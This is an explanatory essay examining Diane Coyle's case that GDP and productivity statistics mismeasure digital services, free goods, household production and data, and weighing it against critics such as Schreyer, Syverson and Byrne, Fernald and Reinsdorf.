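# Diane Coyle's case that GDP and productivity statistics mismeasure digital and AI change

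## What do GDP and productivity measure, and what is Coyle's objection?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a period, minus the value of the inputs used up in making them, mostly at market prices. Productivity statistics compare that output with the labour and equipment used to produce it. Governments use these figures to plan budgets, and many people read them as a guide to whether life is getting better. Diane Coyle, Bennett Professor of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge, argues that statisticians still compile them using a framework from the 1940s, which poorly measures an economy full of free apps, software and data.

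Coyle took a doctorate in economics at Harvard in 1985 and was economics editor of the British newspaper *The Independent* from 1993 to 2001, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy, where she directs research. *The Weightless World* (1997) was an early book on an economy whose value lies increasingly in things without physical weight. *GDP: A Brief but Affectionate History* (2014) was fairly favorable to GDP, but *The Measure of Progress* (2025, second edition September 2026) is much more critical. In an interview, Technology Policy Institute's *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle on Two Think Minimum* (2025), she attributed her change of view mainly to changes in the economy, saying that GDP still moves with jobs and incomes, but less closely than it did. She had also hoped for more from the 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international rulebook for compiling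 GDP.

### The definitions

Suppose a farmer grows wheat without buying any supplies and sells it to a miller for £1. The miller sells the flour to a baker for £2, and the baker sells the bread for £4. The three sales total £7, but this counts the wheat three times. Wheat and flour are intermediate inputs here, which are things a firm buys and uses up in making something else. Statisticians subtract the £3 spent on them, leaving £4 to count towards GDP.

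A total in the prices of the day is nominal GDP. It goes up when a country makes more and also when prices rise, so statisticians divide it by a price index, the deflator, to get real GDP. Two formulas then give output and labour productivity:

real output = nominal output ÷ price index

labour productivity = real output ÷ hours worked

Double deflation is the better method for a single industry. It removes price changes separately from the industry's output and its inputs, because the two sets of prices may move differently.

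Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth left over after growth in labour and capital:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Nobody observes TFP directly. It is a residual, and any error in the other terms ends up in it.

A small error in the deflator can greatly distort measured productivity growth. In an example where hours worked stay the same, nominal output rises from £100bn to £105bn in a year. If prices truly rose by 2%, real output is 105 ÷ 1.02, or £102.9bn, and labour productivity grew by 2.9%. If statisticians put the price rise at 3%, perhaps because they missed an improvement in quality, they get real output of £101.9bn and productivity growth of 1.9%, about a third below the true rate. If capital grew by 2% and earns a third of all income, TFP growth is also understated by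 one percentage point, at 1.3% instead of 2.3%.

Coyle, in *The Urgent Need For Revolutionizing Economic Statistics*, calls real-terms figures "hypothetical constructs". One simple price formula calculates what last year's purchases would cost today, and another calculates how the price of today's purchases has changed since last year. Both are hard to apply when the products themselves change, and comparisons across the 18 years since the first iPhone are very hard to interpret. She adds that all the formulas assume that products substitute for one another and that people buy the same mix of things as their incomes grow. The claim about substitutes is too sweeping, since a fixed-basket index is exact for a shopper who never substitutes. The point about incomes is stronger, because poorer households spend a much larger share of their money on food and energy, and no single index describes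 everybody's cost of living.

She also complains that productivity analysis draws attention to new machines and gadgets, when the great gains of the past owed much to better processes. In *Is the SNA Still Useful?*, a review of her book, Schreyer (2025), a former chief statistician of the OECD, answers that TFP is meant to capture this, because a better process gets more output from the same resources. He seems right about the concept, but in practice TFP captures better processes only if output has been measured properly.

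The production boundary separates activities that count towards GDP from those that do not. As Coyle explains in *Do-it-yourself digital* (2019), sales by firms fall inside it, and so do government services, even though they are not sold in a market. Vegetables that a family grows for its own table also count, at least in principle, but cooking them counts only if the family pays a cook. The rulebook gives three reasons for excluding unpaid household services like cooking: they have little effect on the rest of the economy, they do not change tax revenue, and they have no market price.

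Housing is the big exception. Statisticians add an imputed rent to GDP for homeowners, as though they rented their homes from themselves. Otherwise GDP would fall whenever tenants bought the houses they lived in. Coyle sees no difference in principle between owning a home instead of renting and using a washing machine at home instead of a launderette, but statisticians make no such adjustment for washing machines. She grants that the difference in scale matters in practice.

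### Coyle's thesis

*The Measure of Progress* describes the GDP framework as "a distorting lens, or even a set of blinkers". The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, quotes supporting figures: about half the economy was measurable in 1947, less than a third in 1990, and probably only about a fifth by 2019. The measurable sectors are those such as farming and manufacturing, where a statistician can count bushels or cars. The unit of output in a bank or a hospital is much less clear.

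Coyle stresses four gaps in the statistics. Free digital services have no price, so GDP does not include what users get from them. Price indices may miss improvements in quality. Statisticians capture only some intangible assets, which are lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, research and data. And people increasingly do for themselves what firms used to do for them, such as booking travel. This is household production, meaning unpaid work at home that someone else could be paid to do.

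A sector that is hard to measure could be doing better or worse than the figures suggest, so Coyle's objection does not imply that growth is much higher than reported. When the Technology Policy Institute asked her whether measurement gaps explain weak productivity growth, she answered "yes and no" and named ageing populations and inequality as real drags on growth.

Schreyer objects to the charge that the framework dates from the 1940s. Statisticians have revised it repeatedly. The 1993 SNA included illegal market activity in principle, and the 2008 version counts research and development, software and databases as assets. The 2025 revision contains the first internationally agreed standard for measuring unpaid household services, and a chapter that covers natural, human and social capital alongside economic capital. Coyle calls the latest changes "very incremental". Both descriptions are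 fair. The accounts cover much more than they used to, but the two things Coyle most wants to change remain: unpaid household services are still in supplementary accounts outside headline GDP, and valuations stay as close as possible to market prices.

### Is real GDP a measure of welfare?

These complaints reflect an old dispute about what GDP is for. The dispute centres on consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. Someone who would have paid £30 for a £10 book gets £20 of surplus, but nominal GDP includes only the £10.

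Ahmad and Schreyer (2016), in *Measuring GDP in a Digitalised Economy*, argue that this is not a defect, because GDP is meant to measure production and income rather than welfare. Buyers of ordinary market products have always received a surplus that GDP leaves out, so a free search engine is not a special case, and broadcasters were giving away programmes paid for by advertising long before the internet. They also oppose extending the production boundary to include online self-service. Statisticians would have to choose a subjective price for the time people spend booking their own flights, and would then have no good reason to exclude cooking, decorating and assembling furniture. Ahmad and Schreyer argue that GDP would lose most of its use as a guide to policy if it included so much non-market activity. They accept that digital products have widened the gap between production and welfare,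 and recommend publishing other indicators alongside GDP.

Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, puts it more bluntly: "GDP isn't welfare. It never has been welfare." One practical reason to keep the two separate is that a finance ministry forecasting revenue needs to know about flows of money, and it cannot tax the £20 of pleasure a reader gets from a book.

Coyle accepts that nominal GDP leaves out consumer surplus by definition, but she argues in *Do-it-yourself digital* that once statisticians remove price changes to calculate real GDP, "there is an implicit welfare judgment". For example, a phone might cost £500 in both years but have a better camera in the second. If buyers elsewhere pay £50 extra for such a camera, a statistician can treat the new phone as the old one at £450. This adjustment, which is based on what buyers value, lowers the recorded price by 10%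 and raises real output per phone by 11%.

A defender of the production view could answer that the statistician might instead use the extra cost of making the camera, as some producer price indices do. Ahmad and Schreyer point out that, in theory, a market price reflects both the buyer's valuation of one more unit and the maker's cost of supplying it, so the two methods should agree. For a free product, they need not. Ahmad and Schreyer also concede part of Coyle's point, because some consumer welfare does enter real GDP through price indices built from the consumer's perspective, which aim to track the cost of keeping a household equally well off. Schreyer's review goes a little further and describes GDP as distinct from welfare but "certainly not independent" of it.

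Coyle is right that statisticians already measure consumer surplus, to the extent that real GDP growth captures what buyers gain when prices fall. Suppose households buy ten of something at £10 each. The price drops to £8 and they buy twelve and a half, so nominal consumption stays at £100. Real consumption, measured at the old price, rises from £100 to £125. The buyers save £20 on the ten they would have bought anyway and gain up to £5 on the extra ones, so their surplus grows by between £20 and £25, which is close to the £25 rise in real consumption.

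But this works only for a change in surplus, on a product that has a price in both years. Real GDP leaves out the surplus that buyers already enjoyed at £10. It also leaves out most of the gain from a wholly new product, unless statisticians estimate the price at which nobody would have bought it and treat its arrival as a fall from that price. A product that is free throughout has no weight in the index because nobody spends money on it. Coyle's reply refutes the claim that real GDP has nothing to do with welfare. It also shows that the line between what belongs in real GDP and what doesn't is hard to draw, especially where products are new or improving quickly, but it does not show that all consumer surplus belongs there.

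Coyle does not seem to want all of the surplus from free digital goods included in GDP. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has proposed adding it, but Coyle told the Technology Policy Institute that his measure still doesn't account for the limited hours people have to spend on free services.

Her other argument is that GDP already includes much that has no market price. Barker's (2025) review of her book *The Measure of Progress* reports her observation that more than 60% of UK GDP is non-market or imputed, mostly government services, rents and the charges that banks collect through interest margins. This weakens the objection that imputing values would spoil GDP. It gives less support to including consumer surplus, because the existing imputations mostly rely on costs or on the prices of similar things, such as the rent on a comparable house, and do not try to estimate everything a buyer might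 have been willing to pay.

Coyle also objects that almost all policy debate treats GDP as an indicator of welfare, regardless of what national accountants intended. Jorgenson (2018), in *Production and Welfare*, draws a different lesson from this misuse. Simon Kuznets, who built early estimates of American national income, wanted a separate welfare measure within the accounts, and Jorgenson argues that people used GDP for that purpose because the measure was missing. He read Coyle's 2014 book as agreeing emphatically that GDP measures production. A policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP, 2026) points to part of a remedy already in the accounts, which include figures for household income and consumption. These track households' economic welfare closely, but economists and journalists use them little compared with GDP per head.

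### Comprehensive wealth

Coyle's own solution mostly does not involve redefining GDP. In *The Measure of the Wealth of Nations*, an excerpt she adapted from her book for Skeptic, she first considers the alternatives. Surveys of life satisfaction are a poor national yardstick because people rate themselves relative to the scale, and a 7 out of 10 may not mean the same thing twenty years later. Composite indices build the trade-offs into a single number, often without a theory to justify the weights. Dashboards, which display many indicators side by side, leave the weighting to the user, and their contents can be arbitrary. Someone close to the United Nations talks on development goals told her about a discussion of how tall a plant must be to count as a tree, since counting coffee bushes could change a country's deforestation figures.

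She settles on comprehensive wealth, a national balance sheet to set beside GDP. It would cover produced capital (buildings, machines), natural capital (minerals, clean water, a stable climate), human capital (skills and health) and social capital (trust, working institutions). Her full list separates out institutions and knowledge, which makes six. Adding such different things together requires a price for each:

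change in wealth = the sum, over all assets, of shadow price × change in quantity

A shadow price is what one more unit of an asset contributes to people's well-being, now and in the future, whether or not any market pays for it. If a country fells a forest, sells the timber for £10m and spends the money on consumption, GDP goes up. But if the standing forest was worth £15m in flood protection and later harvests, the country is £15m poorer, and GDP does not record that loss. According to economic theory, a rise in comprehensive wealth means a rise in social well-being, on the large condition that the shadow prices are right.

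Schreyer thinks getting them right is harder than fixing GDP. The value of a wetland today depends on how the climate, the economy and the population will change over decades, so a statistical office would have to forecast all three. Even measuring human capital, for which methods are well established, requires projections of people's future earnings. The list of assets is also open to dispute. Whether health counts separately from other human capital can change the results enough to damage their credibility. The existing problems would also remain, because a statistician who cannot deflate software or value a free product for GDP cannot do so for a balance sheet either. In a shorter version of the review, *Rethinking economic measurement*, he writes that putting shadow prices on trust or ecosystems stretches the limits of what is feasible.

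Coyle admits much of this. She calls the valuation "problematic" and asks how anyone would count the accumulated know-how of a top law firm. In the interview, she argues that compiling the first GDP figures was a big task too. The comparison only partly supports her case, because the statisticians of the 1940s could use records of actual sales and wages, and no such records exist for trust.

Kling doubts that a sum of separate items can represent a country's wealth, because its institutions affect how productive all its other assets are. In principle, shadow prices can account for this when changes are small, because the price of better courts would include their effect on factories and farms. But working out that price takes a model of the whole economy, which raises Schreyer's problem again.

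Schreyer would keep comprehensive wealth as a way of thinking, put money values only on assets where the results are robust, and report the rest in physical or other non-monetary units. This approach is more feasible and could start now, but it lacks the common unit that drew Coyle to the idea. Governments would have to weigh hectares of forest against survey answers about trust, which is much the same difficulty Coyle finds with dashboards.

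## What do the statistics miss when services go digital?

A national balance sheet would still depend on good price indices, and those for digital services are often poor. Coyle's most detailed evidence comes from British telecoms, where engineers saw very fast progress while official figures showed a decline.

### Quality change in telecoms

*A Comparison of Deflators for Telecommunications Services Output* (Abdirahman, Coyle and colleagues, 2020) reports that data use in the UK grew by nearly 2,300% between 2010 and 2017. Yet the telecommunications industry's real value added (its output minus its inputs) fell by 8% between 2010 and 2016.

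The official deflator for telecoms services rose by about 3% from 2010 to 2017. Two-thirds of the deflator came from the consumer price index and the rest from an index of prices charged to businesses, which covered calls and texts but left out broadband and mobile data. For mobile contracts, the consumer index followed the cheapest tariff that suited each of several typical users. That tariff often relied on older technology, so the index could miss falling prices for newer services even if most customers had already switched to them.

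Abdirahman and colleagues built two alternatives. The first was a revenue-weighted basket that added broadband and mobile data to calls and texts. They weighted the average price of each service by its share of revenue, and the resulting index fell by 37%. The second was a price per unit of data. They treated the whole industry as selling a single service, data transport, and counted a minute of calls as 480 kilobytes and a text as 140 bytes. They then divided total revenue by total data, and this price fell by 96%.

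The choice of deflator makes an enormous difference to real output. In this example, the industry's revenue is 100 in both 2010 and 2017 (in fact it fell by about 6%):

| Deflator | Price change, 2010–2017 | Real output in 2017 (2010 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Official | +3% | 100 ÷ 1.03 = 97 |
| Revenue-weighted basket | −37% | 100 ÷ 0.63 = 159 |
| Price per unit of data | −96% | 100 ÷ 0.04 = 2,500 |

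The two alternatives differ so much because the price per unit weights services by volume, while the basket weights them by revenue. By 2017, broadband and mobile data made up 99.8% of the volume networks carried, but only about 40% of revenue. The collapse in the price of data therefore explains nearly all of the change in the price per unit, but has much less effect on the basket. The basket also includes the charge for fixed-line access, which rose.

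The figure of 2,500 is little more than the growth in data use, since dividing revenue by the price per byte gives the number of bytes. It measures output properly only if customers value every byte equally, which would implausibly make a one-minute call worth about 3,400 texts. The basket has the opposite fault because it treats ordinary calls and WhatsApp calls as unrelated products, so it misses the saving when somebody switches between them. Abdirahman and colleagues therefore treat the two results as outer bounds on the true change in price.

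Abdirahman, Coyle and colleagues narrowed the range in a follow-up, *Telecoms Deflators* (2020). They point out that nobody buys line access for its own sake, so they spread its cost over calls and broadband. They also tried different weights for mobile bundles. Their estimates of the price fall now ranged from 58% to 84%, which would put real output at between 238 and 625 in the example above. That is still a wide range, and they mainly advise statisticians to be aware of how sensitive the index is to the weights.

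Another approach is hedonic adjustment, which prices individual features, as in the earlier example of the phone's camera. Abdirahman and colleagues decided against it because tariffs list advertised speeds, which may differ from actual speeds, and omit coverage and delays. They cite an American study in which Greenstein and McDevitt used this method and found that quality-adjusted broadband prices fell by only 3% to 10% between 2004 and 2009. The country and period are different, but the result suggests that some of the huge fall in the price per unit of data comes from how it was calculated.

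All of the alternative UK estimates of real telecoms output are well above the official figure, so the official figure seems too low, though it is unclear by how much. The effect on national growth has to be worked out separately, because other industries use telecoms as an intermediate input.

### Free services

A free service adds nothing to household consumption in GDP, however many people use it, because its price is zero. Advertisers pay for many free services, but advertising is an intermediate input for the firms that buy it, so statisticians subtract it from those firms' output when they calculate GDP.

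Coyle notes that free services increasingly replace things people used to pay for. Suppose a family uses Google Maps instead of buying a £20 road atlas and spends the £20 on a meal. The family now has both maps and a meal, but total spending has not changed and, if other prices are steady, neither has real GDP.

Coyle and Nguyen (2020), in *Free goods and economic welfare*, tried to value such gains by surveying 10,500 UK adults just before the first Covid lockdown and another 1,600 during it. Respondents chose from a list of price bands the least they would accept to give up each of 30 products, most of them digital. The averages for a year were £3,402 for personal email, £3,095 for online search, £1,278 for Facebook and £694 for Wikipedia.

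The survey answers varied in sensible ways. During the lockdown, the average value respondents placed on online grocery shopping rose by 47%, and the value they placed on Google Maps fell by 21%. Respondents also chose what they would least like to lose from a list that included some of their income. About 40% chose the income when the loss was £10,000 a year, but only 9% did when it was £100.

The amounts are much more doubtful, partly because nobody in the survey had to give anything up. People also tend to demand far more to give up a free service than they would pay to keep it. Coyle and Nguyen cite an American study by Cass Sunstein in which the median user wanted $59 to give up Facebook but would pay only $1 for it. Social media companies' revenues are also low, at about £45 per person a year in the UK.

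A few people with very high valuations also pull up the averages. The median answer for Facebook was £101 to £200. With about 57 million adults in the UK, the average implies that Facebook is worth £73bn a year, while £150 each, roughly the middle of the median band, would come to less than £9bn. The average also depends on how researchers treat the bands. The 2020 paper uses the lower end of each band. Coyle and Nguyen (2023), in *Free Digital Products and Aggregate Economic Measurement*, put the average for Facebook in the same February 2020 survey at £2,159, apparently because they used midpoints.

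Respondents also didn't have to keep to a budget. The 2020 averages for all 30 products add up to about £35,000 per adult, more than the household income of at least a fifth of the sample. The sum makes little sense because many of the products are substitutes. Somebody who lost Facebook could move to Instagram, but not if Instagram disappeared as well. Coyle and Nguyen suggest using time as the budget and weighting each service by the hours people spend on it.

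Coyle and Nguyen seem right to conclude that such surveys are useful for ranking services and tracking changes, but are not ready for use in a national total. A very large total would not imply fast growth, because growth depends on how much the value rises each year. They cite an estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that including several free products would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth. A more conservative method values free services at the prices of their paid versions. *Measuring the value of free digital goods* applies this method to three services and finds that including them would have reduced the fall in real UK household consumption in 2020 by 0.07 to 0.13 percentage points.

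The 2025 SNA leaves the consumption of free platform services out of headline GDP. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft of the SNA's chapter on digital activity, describes an extended account in which countries can show it separately.

### Work that moves into the home

Using a free service also takes time, which GDP ignores. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1965 that the full price of anything people consume includes both:

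full price = money spent + (hours used × value of an hour)

His example was shaving. Suppose a barber charges £5 for a shave that takes the customer 45 minutes, including the walk and the queue. If the customer's time is worth £12 an hour, the full price is £14. With a safety razor, the customer can shave at home in ten minutes for 50p, at a full price of £2.50. Shaving has become much more efficient, but the statistics record only barbers' loss of £5 of business and the sale of a few blades. The recorded productivity of barbershops does not improve, because the improvement took place at home.

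Coyle argues in *Do-it-yourself digital* that the internet is doing the same to banks and travel agents. The share of UK adults who bank online rose from 30% in 2007 to 63% in 2017, and the number of bank branches has fallen by 34% since 2003. Measured productivity in British finance fell by about 18% after 2008. This fits her argument, but the financial crisis began at the same time and could easily explain much of the fall.

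People also make things for others online without pay, such as Wikipedia articles and open-source software. Coyle cites an estimate by Greenstein and Nagle that one free program, the Apache web server, was worth between 1.3% and 8.7% of the US stock of private investment in packaged software.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) values household production in a supplementary account outside GDP. It put the 2014 total at about £1,019bn, compared with £1,817bn of production counted in GDP. Childcare was the largest item, at £321bn, followed by transport at £236bn. Most of these activities predate the internet, so the total does not show how much work the internet has moved into the home.

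The values are also sensitive to the price statisticians choose. The ONS valued 32.5 billion hours of care for children under five at £4.06 an hour. An extra £1 an hour would have added £32.5bn to the account.

No one has the data to measure the digital shift directly, so Coyle uses a simple growth model in which households divide their time between paid work and production at home. One parameter sets how easily home-made services can replace market services. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.6, with everything else fixed, lowers market output from 90% to 72% of its 2000–2007 average. Coyle calls these figures "simply illustrative". The effect could be large if digital technology has made substitution much easier, but there is no evidence that the parameter has changed by that much.

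A fall in market output is also different from a fall in productivity, because paid hours fall too. Take an economy with only shops and banks. Shops produce £2,000 of output in 100 paid hours and banks produce £4,000 in another 100, so average productivity is £30 an hour. There are two ways in which customers might take over 20 hours of paid work:

- **Self-checkouts.** Shops cut 20 hours of work at the tills and sell as much as before. Output is still £6,000, paid hours fall to 180, and measured productivity rises to £33.
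- **Online banking.** Customers do for themselves something that took banks 20 hours and brought in £1,000. Output falls to £5,000, paid hours fall to 180, and measured productivity drops to £28.

Measured productivity falls if the output that disappears is worth more per paid hour than the economy's average. In this example, it is worth £50 an hour at the banks and nothing at the shops. A real bank may be more like the shops if it closes branches but leaves its charges and interest margins unchanged. The outcome also depends on what the displaced staff do next. So moving work into the home does not always make productivity look worse than it is.

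Shifting work from paid staff to customers can raise official productivity even when the work takes longer. Coyle makes this point about self-checkouts, which rely on shoppers' free labour. If an economy produces £6,000 with 200 hours of paid work, its productivity is £30 an hour. If shoppers then take 25 unpaid hours to do what cashiers did in 20, the same output takes 205 hours in total, and productivity falls to about £29 an hour. The official figure rises to about £33 because it counts only the 180 hours that are still paid.

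Coyle quotes Kuznets, who wrote in 1947 that a large part of America's recorded growth came from businesses taking over work that families used to do. If so, the statistics exaggerated growth when cooking and childcare moved into the market, and may understate it now that some services are moving back into the home.

Coyle proposes regularly collecting data on how people use their time. When she wrote the paper, the ONS had run full time-use surveys only in 2000–01 and 2014–15, while the United States ran them continuously. She wants a new survey, probably based on digital diaries, to separate online leisure from work that people do for their own household or for others. Statisticians could add the results to the household account and read it alongside GDP.

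Such a survey would be valuable because it could show whether people are saving time. But we would still not know what an hour is worth, or whether editing Wikipedia counts as work or a hobby.

### Data as an asset

The 2025 SNA does more about intangible assets, treating data as something firms invest in if the data are in digital form and bring an economic benefit when used in production. Suppose a retailer has sales of £10m and buys £6m of intermediate inputs, so it adds £4m to GDP. Its staff costs include £1m for people who collect and organise data about customers. Their work added nothing beyond the retailer's sales under the old rules, but under the new rules the retailer has also produced a £1m asset for its own use, so its contribution to GDP rises to £5m.

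In *When the economy gets bigger overnight*, Poquiz and Coyle (2026) use experimental figures for the United States and Canada to estimate the effect on Britain. They first say the level of GDP would rise by 1.5% to 2%, or about £40bn to £50bn, but later in the article they put the rise at 1% to 1.5%. The safest reading is a rough range of 1% to 2%, which also assumes that Britain resembles North America.

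The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* (2026) gives a much larger figure for data investment, £287bn to £303bn, or 11% to 12% of the economy's value added. The two figures are easy to confuse, but the larger one includes the software, databases and research that the national accounts already count, as well as analysis that goes well beyond the new asset.

Counting data as investment raises the level of GDP without making the country any richer. It raises growth only if data investment grows faster than the rest of the economy. For example, if data investment is 1.5% of GDP and grows by 8% a year while the rest of the economy grows by 1.5%, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Britain's information and communication sector grew by roughly 8% a year between 2013 and 2023. Poquiz and Coyle think it is too optimistic to expect data investment to grow above trend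 permanently.

The new rules still miss a lot. The UK government lists brands, staff training and better ways of organising a business among the intangible investments that the national accounts leave out. Firms make most of their data themselves and never sell it, so statisticians value it at what it costs to produce. If two datasets each cost £1m, they count equally, even if one is useless and the other transforms a business.

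When statisticians value data by what it costs to produce, automation that halves the cost of preparing a dataset also halves the recorded investment, even though the dataset is just as useful. Real investment would stay the same only if statisticians noticed that the price of producing data had halved.

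## Does mismeasurement explain the productivity slowdown?

All of these gaps can distort measured growth. The mismeasurement hypothesis is the stronger claim that errors in the statistics account for much of the fall in productivity growth since the mid-2000s.

In the United States, output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to late 2015, according to *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016). Growth was also slow from 1974 to 1994, at about 1.5% a year, so the fast decade may be the unusual one. Britain's slowdown dates from the 2008–09 downturn. GDP growth, which is only a rough guide to productivity growth, fell there from 2.9% a year in 1998–2007 to 1.8% in 2010–2019, based on figures from before the revisions in ONS (2021).

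The economist Robert Gordon argues that smartphones and social media have far less economic value than earlier inventions such as electricity, indoor sanitation and modern transport, and he sees the American boom of 1995–2004 as a one-off. Other sceptics, including Syverson, accept that digital technology may be very valuable to its users, but argue that measurement errors are too small or too constant to explain the slowdown. Coyle argues that mismeasurement is one of several causes, alongside the financial crisis and demographic change. She and the sceptics agree that the statistics miss things, and disagree mainly about how much this contributes to the slowdown.

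### Syverson's four tests

Syverson begins by working out how much output the statistics would have to be missing. Across the whole US economy, growth in output per hour fell by about 0.324 percentage points a quarter. Over the 43 quarters to late 2015, that compounds to about 15%:

1.00324⁴³ ≈ 1.15

GDP was then $18.06 trillion a year, so the missing output comes to $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 for every American. In the published version, *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), he raises the figure to $3 trillion or more.

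If digital products cause the measurement error, productivity growth should have slowed more in countries that use or make more of them. Of the 30 OECD countries Syverson examined, only Spain avoided a slowdown. But the size of the slowdown was not clearly related to the share of households with broadband or the share of digital industries in the economy. The broadband comparison covers only 25 countries, so it can rule out a large effect but not a modest one. Within his margin of error, a country with broadband in 20% more of its homes could still have had an extra slowdown of about 0.3 percentage points a year. The test also cannot detect an error that is equally large everywhere.

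Syverson then compares the missing output with estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet. Most of these estimates, updated to 2015, are between $17bn and $132bn a year. The largest counts people's time as well as their money. It assumes that Americans value nearly 11 hours of leisure a day at the average after-tax wage, and that internet access is worth 3% of the combined value of their income and leisure. The resulting gain since 2004 is $842bn, less than a third of the $2.7 trillion in missing output. Even this comparison favours the mismeasurement hypothesis, because Syverson does not subtract the unmeasured gains that new products also brought during the earlier boom.

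Syverson next calculates how fast digital industries would have had to grow to account for the missing $2.7 trillion. Computer manufacturing, IT services and the information sector, which includes telecoms, software and media, made up 7.7% of US GDP in 2004. Their real value added rose by 64% over the next 11 years. With the missing output included, it would have grown about six times as much, and output per worker would have risen by 363%. In durable goods manufacturing, the fastest-improving major sector of the 1995–2004 boom, output per worker rose by 83%. Prices in the digital industries would have had to fall by 65% instead of the recorded 15%. The British telecoms research suggests that a deflator can be this wrong in one industry, but the error would have to be that large across the whole group to account for the missing output.

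The last test compares GDP calculated from spending with GDP calculated from incomes, which should match apart from errors in the data. If firms were paying people to make products that they then gave away, recorded income might exceed recorded spending. American income did exceed spending from 2005 to 2014, by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year. But the gap had opened in 1998, during the boom, and was larger on average before the slowdown. Labour's share of income also fell after 2004 while the share going to profits rose, the opposite of what we would expect if firms were paying workers to make free products.

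This is the weakest of the four tests. A firm that pays wages to make something it gives away records a loss equal to those wages, so total income should not rise. A faulty deflator would not create a gap either, because the comparison uses current prices.

Syverson calls his results suggestive and concludes that "much if not most of the productivity slowdown is real". The tests are much better at showing that mismeasurement cannot explain the whole slowdown than at ruling out that it explains, say, a tenth or a fifth of it.

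### Why a constant error cannot cause a slowdown

Statistics can understate growth every year without creating a slowdown. What matters is whether the error has grown:

recorded slowdown = true slowdown + increase in the annual error

If the official figures for American productivity growth had always been half a percentage point too low, true growth would have fallen from 3.3% to 1.8%, which is still a slowdown of 1.5 points. To explain the whole slowdown, the error would have to have risen from 0.5 points a year before 2005 to 2 points a year afterwards.

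Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, looked for an increase in mismeasurement and did not find one. Measurement errors were already large in the 1990s. For example, video recorders and mobile phones entered the US consumer price index about a decade after they appeared in shops, when their prices had fallen by around 80%.

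Byrne and colleagues recalculated growth using better price indices for computers and communications equipment, rougher corrections for software, and a broader measure of intangible investment. They also made small adjustments for changes such as online shopping and faster internet access. Together, these changes raised estimated labour productivity growth both in 1995–2004 and afterwards, but they raised it more in the earlier period, so the slowdown was slightly larger than in the official figures. The main reason is that the United States had begun to import more of its computers. The price indices for this equipment had become somewhat less accurate, but they applied to a much smaller part of American production. The changes made the slowdown in total factor productivity (TFP) only modestly smaller.

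Productivity also slowed in industries where output is relatively easy to measure, such as manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade. The economy's shift towards services, which are harder to measure, made almost no difference to the total.

Byrne and colleagues leave most of the value of free digital services out of their corrections, because they see it as something households produce with their own time. They cite an estimate that including it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. That is about a sixth of the roughly 1.75-point slowdown in their data, and the share would be smaller if free television and other earlier products had provided similar gains.

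### Coyle's reply

Coyle does not dispute most of these calculations. She accepts that previous researchers found each effect of digital technology fairly small, but thinks several small effects could add up, especially if errors in the deflators have grown. She also argues that these researchers have overlooked work moving from firms into the home, such as online banking and travel booking. Byrne and colleagues do mention such shifts, including tax software replacing paid tax preparers, but decline to put a value on them because the result would depend too much on the model.

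A constant measurement error can't explain a slowdown in productivity growth, but a recent shift of activity into the home could help explain it. Home broadband spread from about 2000 and smartphones from 2007, so any error they caused would have grown. The timing fits Britain better than the United States, where productivity growth slowed before the first iPhone.

How well the reply does against Syverson depends on the test:

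| Syverson's test | Does household production answer it? |
|---|---|
| Comparison between countries | No. People need an internet connection to bank or book travel online, so countries with more broadband should have slowed more. |
| Consumer surplus | Partly. Most of the estimates do not count the market output that disappears when households take over a task. But the largest one includes the value of time spent online, and it is still too small. |
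| Growth of digital industries | Yes. The missing output would come from households, so these industries need not have grown implausibly fast. |
| Income and output | Yes. Nobody earns a wage for booking their own holiday, so no gap would appear. |

At $21.90 an hour, the wage Syverson uses to value leisure, filling the $2.7 trillion gap would take more than an hour of extra unpaid work a day for every American, including children. It would take less time if people do these jobs online faster than paid staff used to, but household production could still hardly fill most of the gap. Coyle does not claim that it does, and she stresses that nobody has measured the shift from paid to unpaid work.

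Bean (2016) gives a larger estimate of what the statistics miss in *Independent Review of UK Economic Statistics*, which the British government commissioned. Adults' time online outside work rose from seven hours a week in 2005 to just over 15 in 2014. Bean valued this time at average hourly earnings for people with jobs and at zero for everyone else. Counting the digital activity that official figures miss would then have added 0.35 percentage points a year to growth if those figures already captured two-thirds of digital products, and 0.66 points if they captured one-third.

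Bean's other method uses internet traffic, which grew by about 35% a year in Western Europe. Telecoms services make up about 2% of the British economy, so if their output had grown as fast as traffic, GDP growth would have been about 0.7 percentage points higher.

These figures are large compared with the 1.1-point fall in British GDP growth, but they are weak evidence about its cause. The first method values an hour of watching videos at an hour's wages, but most of that value is leisure, which GDP has never included. The second assumes every byte is equally valuable, which is also the fault in the telecoms price per unit of data. Neither method subtracts what the statistics already missed before 2005. Bean calls the calculations "purely illustrative" and uses them to argue for more research.

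### What happened when Britain changed its statistics

The nearest thing to a trial came in 2021, when the ONS adopted a new telecoms deflator that covers broadband and mobile data. It also introduced double deflation and several other improvements at the same time. ONS estimated the combined effect on average GDP growth:

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 2.9% | 2.7% |
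| 2010–2019 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Slowdown | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |

After the revisions, the slowdown in GDP growth was about a third smaller, a bigger change than the sceptics' work might suggest. If hours worked are unchanged, the revisions carry over to productivity growth. In a companion article, ONS (2021) describes the productivity puzzle as "a little smaller" but still present, and finds that mostly the same industries are behind it.

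Only part of the change supports Coyle's argument. Half of it came from lower growth before the crisis, which the ONS attributes mainly to a better clothing deflator and a more detailed reconciliation of its production and spending figures. Correcting for quality can reduce GDP growth, as it did with computers. The ONS already adjusted for improvements in computers when it measured household spending, but not fully when it measured supply. To make the two consistent, it recorded faster growth in imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP.

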